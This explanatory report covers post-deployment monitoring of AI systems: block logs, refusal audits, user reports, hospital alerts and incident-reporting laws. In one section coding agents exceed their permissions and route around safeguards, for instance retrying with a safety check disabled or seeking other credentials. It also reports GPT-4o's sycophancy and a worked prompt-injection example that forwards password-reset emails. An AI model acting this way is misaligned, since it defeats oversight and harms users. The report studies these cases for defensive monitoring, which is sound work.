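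The usual quality check would not have found this. It measures how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but many more harmless prompts end up above the threshold. In a product where nearly all requests are harmless, the block log could suddenly become fifteen times as long.

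The company can repair the guardrail fairly easily by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that again flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels, and it worked in all nine tests where Shire and Kim report the result. But the company has to protect the stored set from tampering. When carefully chosen harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the reset guardrail caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

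### Hospital alerts in Bern and Ho Chi Minh City

None of these monitors can show why a model fails or what happens after an alert. Hospitals have an advantage because they know what happens to their patients. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedLog, a standard way to record every use of a medical AI model, whether or not it leads to an alert. A record can include the model version, the input, the output, the staff's response and the patient's later care.

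The team in Bern logged the output of a model that warns intensive-care doctors of circulatory or respiratory failure. Staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and in the log of 212 patients, 16.5% of all alarms did come in the first hour. The share was about the same for patients who later deteriorated and for those who remained stable, so the early alarms did little to identify who was in danger, and the hospital stopped sending them to doctors.

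The log also showed a failure that staff could not have noticed at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation would fail within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their last blood test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for improvement. An earlier evaluation had found only a minor effect because it excluded the times when important measurements were missing. A log that recorded only alarms would not have shown the problem either, because the model was failing to raise them.

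After an alarm for circulatory failure, the chance of a new blood test within four hours was 74%, compared with 60% at other times. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor may have independently noticed the same decline that triggered the alarm. If alarms do prompt tests, they also change the model's later predictions, which depend on how recent the tests are.

In Ho Chi Minh City, a model used data from wearable sensors to predict whether tetanus was getting worse. Of its nighttime alerts, 40% had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 15% of its daytime alerts. Noori and colleagues suggest that nursing and treatment make the daytime measurements harder to interpret. Alerts also stayed frequent while patients were recovering, perhaps because the training data included few people at that stage. Both explanations are tentative because the study had only 15 patients.

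Staff were more likely to ignore alerts for the most severely ill patients, possibly because they already knew how ill these patients were. For one patient, staff confirmed 8 alerts and dismissed or doubted 25, but 5 of those 25 came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting every block its users object to as a false positive.

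### Blocked actions of coding agents

A coding agent can attempt something harmful that its user never requested, and a block is then direct evidence about the model.

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a classifier checks risky actions that users would otherwise have to approve themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives three examples of actions it blocked inside the company:

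- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.
- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

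Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents that led to the safeguard. One agent couldn't log in, so it searched for other credentials. Another failed a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. In both cases, as with the failed upload, the model tried to get around an obstacle. A company could test how general this pattern is by comparing blocks that follow an error with blocks that don't.

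Anthropic attributes most such actions to overeagerness or honest mistakes and says it does not currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. The examples are consistent with this, but Anthropic selected them, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. With so few overeager cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the miss rate may be higher for actions that nobody noticed. At the measured rates, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be correct.

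Human approval is an even weaker source of evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests refused only about 5%. A log of user refusals would therefore have missed most of these commands and made the agent look safer as its users grew tired.

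OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

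An agent that accepts a denial and finds a safer route was probably just careless. It would be much more worrying if the agent disguised the same action and tried again. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, and both companies interrupt an agent after repeated denials. In Claude Code, the limit is three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

Even when denials are rare per action, they can affect a noticeable share of sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one denial. This is compatible with the rate of seven denials in 10,000 actions, though that rate comes from a different tool. If each action had a 0.07% chance of denial, a session with 150 actions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

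Trębacz and colleagues warn that internal traffic contains too few rare, dangerous situations, so they also test the reviewer on artificial ones. It blocked 90.3% of the overeager actions in those tests. Real logs can contain artificial cases as well. According to IT Brief UK, a separate OpenAI monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from employees deliberately testing the system. Unless the log marks such tests, an analyst could mistake a month of heavy security testing for a decline in the model's behaviour.

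## Refusal audits, user reports and reporting laws: what people outside the company can see

The logs of coding agents and hospital alerts belong to the organisations that run them, and outsiders see only what those organisations publish. Outsiders can still test which requests a model refuses and collect reports from the people it affects. New laws also make companies report serious incidents, though so far these laws give governments much more information than they give the public.

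### Asking the same questions every two weeks

AI Watchman is a public system that tracks which social issues AI models refuse to write about. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers chose 421 topics. Of these, 401 come from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 are subjects that Chinese censors often suppress.
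2. For each topic they selected up to ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all, and fixed the version of each page so that the text never changes.
3. Every two weeks, a program sends each page to each model with the instruction "repeat after me".
4. The program records whether the model refused.

In the summer of 2025, the system tracked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It sent DeepSeek's chatbot every page in both English and Chinese. It also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier that developers can use separately.

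Some refusals arrive as error codes, such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk". Others are ordinary sentences, so the researchers read the first set of answers from each model and listed typical refusal phrases, such as "I can't repeat". Any later answer that contains a listed phrase counts as a refusal. When GPT-5 came out, they had to write an almost entirely new list. The old list would have missed many of GPT-5's refusals, making a change in wording look like a change in policy.

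The refusal rates for September 2025 were low overall, except for DeepSeek on sensitive Chinese topics:

| System | All pages | Sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Dai, Lurie and colleagues say the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 confirms OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the page's length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Without these refusals, the two models' rates are almost the same, at roughly 1.2% and 1.1%, so GPT-5 may simply be more willing to copy out long texts. Length isn't a fully convincing explanation for GPT-4.1's refusals, though, because the model refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer pages more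 than 380 times.

### Israel, abortion and Taiwan

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. OpenAI had not announced a change on abortion. The Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion pills around that time, and a ceasefire in Gaza was in the news when refusals about Israel increased. Dai, Lurie and colleagues mention both as possible reasons but say they can only speculate. GPT-5 did not become stricter about Israel, so a single company-wide policy probably does not explain GPT-4.1's increase on that topic.

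Each topic had at most ten pages, so these percentages represent very few pages. GPT-5's increase on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models can also respond differently to the same request. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the pages on some dates but not on others, more than the roughly 120 it refused in an average run.

Chance could therefore produce some of the jumps. If a model had a constant 40% chance of refusing each of ten pages, then about 3% of the time one run would have two or fewer refusals and the next would have six or more. Few topics are so borderline, but anyone watching 421 topics will probably see an occasional jump caused by chance alone.

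To check the abortion result, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 several pages, each 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular runs. These results make a real change likely, but nobody had run the same test in August, so we don't know how large the change was.

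More seriously, counting refusals misses cases where a model replaces the requested text with something else. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan in Chinese, English, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. In April it instead produced a text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't count such substitutions as refusals, because finding them takes too much reading by hand. If a model replaced all its refusals with propaganda, its measured refusal rate would fall to zero. GPT-5's measured rate may also be too low, since the model sometimes offers a "neutral" summary or leaves out parts of the text.

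### What a refusal audit can measure

AI Watchman's questions never change, unlike the requests behind a block log, so any change in the answers comes from either the company or chance. The audit is therefore a good way to detect policy changes, including unannounced ones. But it provides no information about misuse, because its only user is a program that submits text from Wikipedia.

The pages are also harmless, so the audit finds excessive caution but not harmful requests that the filters miss. To measure those misses, outsiders would have to send harmful requests themselves, which companies often forbid in their terms of service. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such tests (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*).

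Money is another obstacle. Weekly runs on DeepSeek and both OpenAI models would cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year. Sending every page 100 times would raise this to more than $1 million. It seems more sensible to repeat only the questions where the answers appear to have changed, as the researchers did for abortion.

### Reports from the people affected

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered and agreed with users to a dangerous degree. It encouraged some users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A log of blocked outputs would not have helped detect the problem, because no safeguard had blocked the harmful answers.

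*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of feedback systematic. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would decide in advance what pattern of reports should lead to action, then analyse the reports together as they arrive. For ChatGPT, widespread reports of dangerous flattery might lead OpenAI to restore the previous version.

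Dai, Raji and colleagues emphasise analysing user reports together because one bad answer may be a fluke. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted.

Vaccine safety is their main example of a system that does look for patterns. VAERS, the US database of suspected reactions to vaccines, accepts reports from the public, and analysts check whether a reaction appears unusually often. After COVID-19 vaccinations began, doctors published individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Analysts could have found this sooner if they had separated the reports by age and sex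 from the start.

NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, so pilots can describe their own mistakes to an organisation that cannot take away their licences. An engineer at an AI company might similarly be more open with an independent body than with a regulator that can fine the company.

The choice of administrator matters for AI too. OpenAI knows exactly when it changed ChatGPT and can reverse the change, but it could also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A charity would be more independent, but it would have less information and might run out of money. A business customer falls between the two. In one hospital system, clinicians report mistakes by an AI tool that writes up their appointments. If the reports show, for example, that the tool makes errors when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and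 press the supplier for a correction.

### How to allow for selective reporting

Public reports of harm over-represent groups that complain readily and problems that are easy to turn into a popular post. ChatGPT's flattery was funny as well as dangerous, which helped posts about it spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. These reports also reached national magazines, but Dai, Raji and colleagues found no public response from OpenAI comparable to its response to the flattery. They suspect that individual stories put less pressure on a company than visible evidence of a widespread fault, though they acknowledge the delusions were also harder to fix.

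They don't claim to have removed this bias. An administrator can check a sample of reports, look for outside information about who tends to report, or state an assumption about how much willingness to report varies between groups. One of their earlier studies makes such an assumption in a test for discrimination that analysts can repeat as reports come in.

For example, suppose Black applicants make up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but send 35% of 1,000 complaints about its lending algorithm. Suppose also that they are at most 1.5 times as likely as other applicants to report the same treatment. If the bank treated everyone equally, their expected share of the complaints would be at most

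(1.5 × 20) ÷ (1.5 × 20 + 80) = 27%

The observed 35% is then good evidence of worse treatment. But if members of the group could be 2.5 times as likely as others to report, the limit would be 38%, and the same complaints would not show worse treatment. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about reporting rates that no one can test from the reports alone. The calculation also requires the share of applicants in each group, which an outside organisation may not have.

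User reports are probably most useful for finding faults that annoy or frighten users. A person who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud won't report it, and someone who believes the chatbot's conspiracy theory may see no reason to complain. The system should therefore also accept reports from relatives and victims, as the proposal allows. Organised groups could still flood it with false complaints, as they flood websites with bad reviews.

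### Appeals as evidence of mistakes

User appeals also provide information, mainly about false positives. If a filter blocks the programmer who asked for a working exploit, the programmer can include the contract with the server's owner in an appeal. This gives the company some evidence of the programmer's purpose, which isn't in the block log.

However, appeals give only a very wide range for the number of mistaken bans. Users won 42,000 appeals against Anthropic's account bans in the first half of 2026, so at least that many bans were mistakes if the reviewers judged correctly. If all 11.4 million bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million were mistakes. People with a good case are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true number may be well below 1.2 million, but the published figures don't allow a better estimate.

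A company could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. Changes in appeals may be more useful than the total number. If appeals against biology blocks become more frequent and more successful after a classifier update, the new version is probably stopping legitimate work. Outsiders could see this only if the company published appeals by category and date. A user who rewords the question or switches to another company files no appeal, so a fall in appeals doesn't prove that a filter has improved.

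### The case for mandatory reports

Users and auditors can't see everything that a developer sees, which is one reason to require reports from developers. Bommasani and colleagues argued for this in June 2025, in an expert report that California's governor requested. They argue that incident reports can alert a government to harms that nobody thought to list in advance, and could help companies avoid repeating each other's failures. They recommend mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

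They also expect the costs to be limited, because companies have to report only when something goes wrong. But their own example, the US cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory incident reports, may cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits are probably much larger. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with reactions to vaccines.

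They would begin with a narrow definition of an incident to avoid too many useless reports, and widen it later. This is sensible after Amazon's million false reports to NCMEC, but it conflicts with the aim of finding unexpected harms, because a narrow definition can cover only dangers that people have already imagined. At least at first, users would have to report the other harms voluntarily.

### What companies have to report

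The main rules in Europe, California and New York have different deadlines and starting dates:

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | originally planned for August 2026, but see below |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
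| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring and in some medical devices. Providers of these systems must also carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

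Under the EU Act, a *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm. It also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), even if nobody has been hurt.

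California's definition is much narrower. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
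- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

By this definition, neither Adam Raine's death nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would qualify. The shooting killed or injured fewer than 50 people, and a human carried it out. A similar death in the EU could count as a serious incident if the model had contributed to it. The European rules are therefore far more relevant to the harms that chatbots are most likely to cause at present.

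New York's governor signed amendments in March that will bring the state's law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference is the deadline. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. The text published by the New York State Senate gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they learn enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so they can't wait to report until they have finished investigating. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

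### Blocked attempts and near misses

None of these rules requires a company to report a blocked request just because it was dangerous. If a classifier blocks a request for help with a biological weapon, there is no death, injury or damage to report. The company may still choose to tell the police.

California's rule on deceptive models is the main exception, because it doesn't require harm. Suppose a coding agent disguises a forbidden action to get it past the safety reviewer. Even if the reviewer blocks the action, the company might have to report it, provided the attempt shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The wording is ambiguous about whether an unsuccessful attempt counts. An agent that openly tries a forbidden action and accepts the denial would not meet the definition.

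Reporting laws can reasonably leave out ordinary blocks, since most are false positives and the total would depend largely on how strict each company's filters are. But the laws also leave out nearly all near misses, which is harder to defend. If two safeguards fail and an employee happens to notice a dangerous answer, other developers could learn as much from that as from an actual accident. Governments could require reports of such cases without asking for every block.

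The public will see very little of what companies do report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and New York's reports are exempt too, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking how well the reporting system works. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help other governments but not the public.

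In California, members of the public can also submit reports, but the state has to review only those from developers. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without names. A low number in the first summary could mean that few incidents occurred, that companies failed to notice some, or that some fell outside the definition. A sudden rise in a later year would be just as ambiguous, like the jump in trafficking reports after the REPORT Act.

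## How a monitoring system built on block logs could be designed

A yearly count of incidents is ambiguous when nobody can check what caused it to change. A company that designs its own block log can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance what to record. The seven cases so far suggest which problems to prepare for:

| Case | Data source | What it revealed | Main bias | Remedy | Still unknown |
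|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | Spontaneous reports | Uveitis made up 74.5% of its reports | No count of patients treated | Review of individual cases | How often the reaction occurs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Published figures on blocks | Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% | The filter changed | Run both filters on the same traffic | Whether the new filter misses more harm |
| Clio | Clusters of conversations | A spam network and the filters' blind spots | One model judged another | Human review of unflagged conversations | How much harm the filters miss |
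| CyberTipline | Companies' reports | Amazon sent 73% of the AI-related reports | One company's reports hid the others' | Separate reports by origin | What a third of the other reports were about |
| Adam Raine and Tumbler Ridge | One user's flags and refusals | Repeated warning signs | Missing outcomes | Review by a person, feedback from police | Whether stepping in would have helped |
| Guardrails and hospital alerts | Logs of inputs and outputs | New attacks and model faults | Filters mostly recognise familiar harm | Compare traffic with a reference period | How long new threats went unnoticed |
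| Refusal audits and user reports | Fixed test questions, complaints | Unannounced changes in models | Selective reporting | Repeat the questions, check who reports | How much misuse occurs |

Most of these remedies need information that someone has to collect at the time, such as the filter's version or a sample of allowed traffic, because a better formula can't make up for its absence later.

### Earlier proposals

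The idea of monitoring AI like medicines is several years old. In 2021 Embi proposed the word *algorithmovigilance* for the monitoring of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, then described five practices that AI could take over from drug safety:

- evaluating a system again after approval, with data from other hospitals and later periods
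- collecting case reports from anyone who deals with the system, including patients
- using standard terms for data and models
- testing whether the system caused the harm
- telling staff and patients about known failures

The fourth practice is probably the most useful for block logs. Besides replaying an error, investigators can run an *ablation study*, removing one part of the system at a time to find which one caused it. Balendran and colleagues warn that automatic logs may lack the context needed for this.

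*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, October 2026) proposes a system of outside evaluation with three tiers: simulated users, tests by human experts, and continuous monitoring after release. The monitoring would adapt drug-safety methods and use a separate baseline for each age group. Longer sessions might mean that adults find a chatbot useful but that teenagers are becoming dependent on it, and an average over all users would hide the difference. Findings would go to the company and to regulators according to severity rather than number.

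Nobody has tested this system yet, and Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that the psychological traits behind their age groups still need to be validated. A company would also have to know its users' ages. Both proposals focus on harm that reaches people, so they don't cover what to do with records of harm that a filter may have prevented.

### What to record

Before collecting data, the company should write down the question it wants to answer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest a template with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts, and over what period. For an email assistant, the question might be how many of the accounts that use it send requests each week for help with phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

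Each block would then need at least the following fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Time and product | find out where and when a change began |
| Model, classifier and policy versions | separate changes in the safeguards from changes in use |
| Type of event (refusal, input block, output block, fallback or flag) | separate evidence about the model from evidence about the request |
| Category, score and threshold | recalculate the count for a stricter threshold |
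| Triggering source (user's words, file, email, web page, memory or model output) | separate people who attempt misuse from people who receive harmful material |
| Coded account and conversation numbers | count repeated attempts once |
| Test marker | leave out employees' experiments |
| Reviewer's verdict, if there is one | estimate how many blocks were correct |

Designers of a block log could easily forget to record the policy version along with the classifier version. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier before retraining it, so the classifier version alone would not show which requests the company had decided to allow.

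Even carefully maintained databases can contain many duplicates. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* (2026) started with 21.6 million records from the US drug database and removed 3.4 million duplicates, about 16%. The share could easily be higher in a block log, because a frustrated user can resend a question within seconds.

### Counting use as well as blocks

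For every product, the company should also store weekly totals of requests, conversations and active accounts. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how readily people report, how much they use AI, and how much harm each use causes. They therefore estimate the trends in use and in harm per use separately, and name each combination:

| | Use is falling | Use is rising |
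|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | concentrating | escalating |
| Harm per use is falling | receding | mitigating |

If the evidence for either trend is too weak, they do not classify it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes similar labels for the phases of a harm, such as "rare emergence" and "rapid expansion", which regulators could use to decide when to tighten supervision.

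An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how badly raw counts can mislead. They searched a public incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and got a count of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 count is at least 5,000 times higher, but it came from only 12 entries, a few of which covered very many conversations.

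An AI company can measure use directly, so the harder part is estimating harm, which requires a random audit.

### How large the audit should be

Even a modest sample can reveal cases that a safety classifier misses. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. An AI judge marked 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash's safety classifier had caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed 80 that the classifier had missed. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the classifier didn't recognise.

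In 77 of the 80 cases, Ash had still given the user crisis resources. The filter can therefore miss a conversation without the whole system failing, so the audit should count filter misses and system failures separately.

Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had offered help in all six. When a sample of *n* conversations contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million conversations.

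Even a much larger sample can leave a wide range for the miss rate. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), reviewers found 4 toxic conversations among 4,800 that an AI model had rated harmless, so the 95% interval runs from 0.023% to 0.213%.

The company should base the size of each audit on the change it wants to detect. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of missed harm between two audits, the first must contain about 25 harmful conversations. Each audit therefore needs 50,000 allowed conversations if one in 2,000 is harmful, and 2.5 million if one in 100,000 is, so the rarest harms require another method.

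Fifty thousand is manageable if a language model does most of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that this made each label about 95% cheaper than human review at Pinterest, where the system now processes over a million items a day. Labelling mistakes can look like a rise in violations, so they label the same items again before accepting an increase, and send the items that most affect the estimate to experts.

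### Filter updates

At each update, the company would run the old and new classifiers in parallel, as described for Fable 5. The audit provides a second way to compare results before and after the update, because its estimate does not depend on the filter's decisions. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a sharp decline in the risk score they use to choose items, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, although their intervals became up to 63% wider.

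This works only if the audit's labels stay comparable over time. When the company replaces the model that assigns them, it should have the new model relabel an old sample, which requires keeping the sample's text.

### Which statistic to use, and how to report it

Within one company, the main measure should be the number of accounts with at least one blocked output per million active accounts, calculated for each product and category. The company can monitor this rate over time with MaxSPRT or a cumulative sum, and can use the proportional reporting ratio to help direct alerts to the right specialists.

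A body that pools reports from several companies usually lacks these denominators. It could instead calculate the shrunken information component separately for prompts, uploads, training data and public complaints, then repeat the calculation without the largest reporter. Someone still has to read the cases in either setting.

Drug-safety researchers have rules for publishing disproportionality analyses, called READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) explains why the rules were needed. More than 75% of published analyses left out details that others would need to understand or repeat them, and more than 66% over-interpreted their results, for instance by treating a ratio as a risk.

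In response, 34 experts agreed on a checklist of 14 items, with four more for the abstract. The items include naming the type of data in the title, justifying the comparison group, saying whether anyone reviewed individual cases, and presenting all results. For block logs, it would make sense to add the filter and policy versions, the unit of counting, and the share of traffic that the company could not examine.

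The checklist tells researchers how to report an analysis but not how to conduct one. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative, because nobody has demonstrated it on real examples. But a reader who knows which groups an analyst compared can at least recognise a bad comparison.

### A fast route for grave cases

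Statistics are too slow for some events. For these, European drug regulators keep a list of *designated medical events*, conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines (European Medicines Agency, *Signal management*).

An AI company's list might include a model starting to write usable instructions for a biological weapon, a credible threat against a particular person, and an agent hiding an action from its reviewer. After even one such event, a person would read the exchange the same day.

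The list has to define events narrowly. If every biology block qualified, a filter like Fable 5's could send reviewers thousands of harmless questions a day. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) gives drug companies three working days to report an urgent safety issue, but also warns them not to overload this channel with less urgent information. A second, more accurate classifier could select the cases, and employees should be able to add any that worry them.

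### When to close a signal

Under the European rules, a signal can fail in two ways. A *non-validated* signal has too little evidence to justify further analysis. A *refuted* signal had enough evidence to investigate, but the investigation couldn't establish that the drug was the cause. New evidence can reopen either case. The European Medicines Agency also expects organisations to record when and why they made each decision.

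For a block log, the company could adopt these rules:

| Outcome | What the company must show before closing |
|---|---|
| Counting error | The increase disappears once it removes duplicates and tests and allows for growth |
| Filter change | The old classifier shows no increase, and the audit finds no increase in missed harm |
| Not validated | The records are too thin to judge, and someone has set a date to look again |
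| Refuted | Reviewers have read a sample of agreed size and found no new harm |
| Confirmed | The company has made a change and tested that it works |

The monitoring team should write its rules for closing an alert before the first alert arrives, because busy staff will be tempted to accept the first harmless explanation. A fall in blocks should never be enough on its own to close an alert, since attackers may have learned to get past the filter.

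### Which parts have been tried

Most of the parts already exist somewhere, but usually for another purpose:

| Part | Closest example in use | Apparently untested |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed record | Pinterest saves the model, prompt and policy version with its audit labels | A block log with all the fields above |
| Random audit | Pinterest's daily samples | A regular audit of a general chatbot with published results |
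| Parallel filters | Anthropic's one-month shadow deployment | An old filter kept running for months as a reference |
| Disproportionality | Drug regulators' routine screening | A test on real block logs |
| Fast route and closing rules | European drug regulation | Suitable lists and thresholds for AI |

The combination, the suggested fields and the closing rules are all inferences from these separate examples. A company could test the system by replaying an old log that contains a known wave of misuse, to see how early the system would have raised an alert and how many false alerts it would have raised first.

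### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an email assistant can read a user's inbox and forward messages. In a normal week, one million accounts use it, and the log contains 200 phishing blocks from 160 accounts. Then, in one week, the number of blocks jumps to 420, as if twice as many people were trying to write phishing emails. The company checks the simplest explanations first:

| Check | Normally expected | Observed | Remaining increase |
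|---|---|---|---|
| Count all blocks | 200 | 420 | 110% |
| Count each account once | 160 | 264 | 65% |
| Allow for growth to 1.2 million accounts | 192 | 264 | 38% |
| Use the old classifier's verdicts | 192 | 256 | 33% |

The last check is necessary because a new classifier went live that Monday and could have caused a false alert. The old classifier blocks 256 accounts. If the normal rate is stable, the probability of that many by chance is below one in 100,000, so the investigation continues. If the old classifier had blocked only 195, the update would have explained almost the whole increase, and the company could have closed the alert after checking the audit.

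The next step is to look at where the blocked text came from:

| Triggering source | Normally expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 144 accounts | 150 accounts |
| Email in the inbox | 48 accounts | 114 accounts |

The assistant is reading more suspicious emails that other people have sent to users. The original suspicion that users were writing more phishing emails was wrong. Without the field for the triggering source, the company might have started banning users who were the targets of phishing.

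Reviewers read one blocked exchange from each of the 114 accounts. In 68 of these exchanges, the email contains an invisible instruction for the assistant to forward password-reset messages to an outside address. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The other 46 contain ordinary phishing emails or harmless warnings from banks.

The company also needs to know which attacks the filter missed. Its routine audit of 10,000 conversations found none, but with four million conversations that week, there could still be about 1,200. Staff therefore search the stored conversations for similar text and find 30 attacks that the filter allowed. In three of them, the assistant forwarded a message.

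Those three cases go straight to the fast route. The company switches off automatic forwarding and warns the affected users the same day, while the investigation continues.

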